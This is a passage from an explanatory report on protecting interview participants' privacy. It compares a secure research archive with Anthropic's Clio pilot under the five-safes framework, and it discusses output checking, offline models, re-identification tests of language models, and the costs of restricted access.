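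| | Question | Archive of vets' interviews | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A study of depression among rural vets | Legal and privacy staff reviewed each study |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Trained researchers who sign an agreement | Three groups that Anthropic already knew |
| Safe settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | A remote desktop with no downloads | Conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers |
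| Safe data | How risky are the data themselves? | Transcripts without names | Group summaries and totals only |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff check every table and quotation | Staff checked every group summary |

The archive in the third column is a secure research environment, where researchers can analyse the transcripts but take away only results that staff have approved. The vet's transcript can therefore still mention the flood, as long as no published quotation does.

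Checkers have clear rules for numbers, such as the common one that each figure must be based on at least ten people. No such rule exists for quotations, and a checker who has never been to Aldery may not realise that "the winter the river came through" identifies someone. The archive can ask a colleague who knows the area, or test the quotation with a search agent once the researcher has removed anything obviously identifying. But the test sends parts of the quotation to a search company.

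A language model could also read every proposed output and flag risky passages for staff. It should not make the final decision, since Clio's checker missed all 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

### When the researcher brings a model

An approved researcher may want a model to sort hundreds of interviews by theme. If the model runs on an outside company's computers, the transcripts leave the secure environment. The archive can instead install an open model on its own machines and block internet access. Without internet access, the model also can't look up the flood in a local newspaper.

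Restricting access does not remove what a model learned in training. In the *AgentDoxx* test, some open models used that knowledge to name people without web search. A rural vet is less likely than those people to appear in a model's training data, but for interviews with scientists or politicians, the archive should test the model on the collection before researchers use it.

A model may also name someone when the researcher has asked only about themes. The archive controls the model's settings, which it could not do after a public release, so it can add an instruction not to identify anyone. Researchers cannot simply delete this instruction. Such instructions reduced identification in tests but did not always prevent it.

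Staff can use logs of researchers' questions to notice someone trying to find a name. The logs also contain passages from the interviews and perhaps the model's guesses, so they need the same protection as the transcripts. If a researcher trains a model on the interviews, the archive should treat that model as an output too, because it may have memorised parts of the interviews.

### Public release or a defined group

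The ICO's guidance treats publication to the world as riskier than disclosure to a defined group. A publisher can set terms for a defined group that it cannot set for everyone who might read a public interview. These terms can forbid attempts to identify people, limit copying, control the other data that researchers bring in, and set penalties.

Restricted access protects the vet mainly because her neighbours are not in the group. A contract protects her less if a researcher grew up in Aldery and recognises her without trying. The archive should ask about such connections before it grants access.

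When access is restricted, who gets it matters as much as how many people do. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to publish de-identified responses or share them with selected outsiders such as researchers or journalists, subject to choices participants make during the interview. The ICO lists journalists as possible intruders, so a publisher that gives them access needs a firm agreement about what they may look for.

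Restricted access can also justify weaker technical protection. In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines criticises Anthropic for presenting Clio as safe by design, but says Clio may not need differential privacy if the company keeps the results internal. That argument weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic published the summaries from its pilot.

### What restricted access costs

Restricting access slows research. Anthropic's partnerships began in February 2026, and by August only the Stanford group had finished its full report. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, partly because its staff reviewed each study and every group summary by hand.

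Other researchers also find it harder to check the results. Anyone can reanalyse the summaries that Anthropic published, but nobody outside the company can check whether the model sorted the conversations correctly. A secure archive makes checking easier because a second team can apply to read the same transcripts, though that team may wait months or be refused.

Participants have to trust the archive and every researcher it admits, because researchers who break a contract can be punished but can't be made to forget a name. When a company holds the data, the public must also trust the company to admit researchers who might criticise it. Anthropic's agreements let the three groups publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic chose the groups and decided which summaries they received.

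Releasing tables or restricting access does not protect text that is already public. If a vet described a flood in an archived interview and also on a public forum, a farmer who has fallen out with her can still find the forum post, even if the archive tightly restricts access to the interview.
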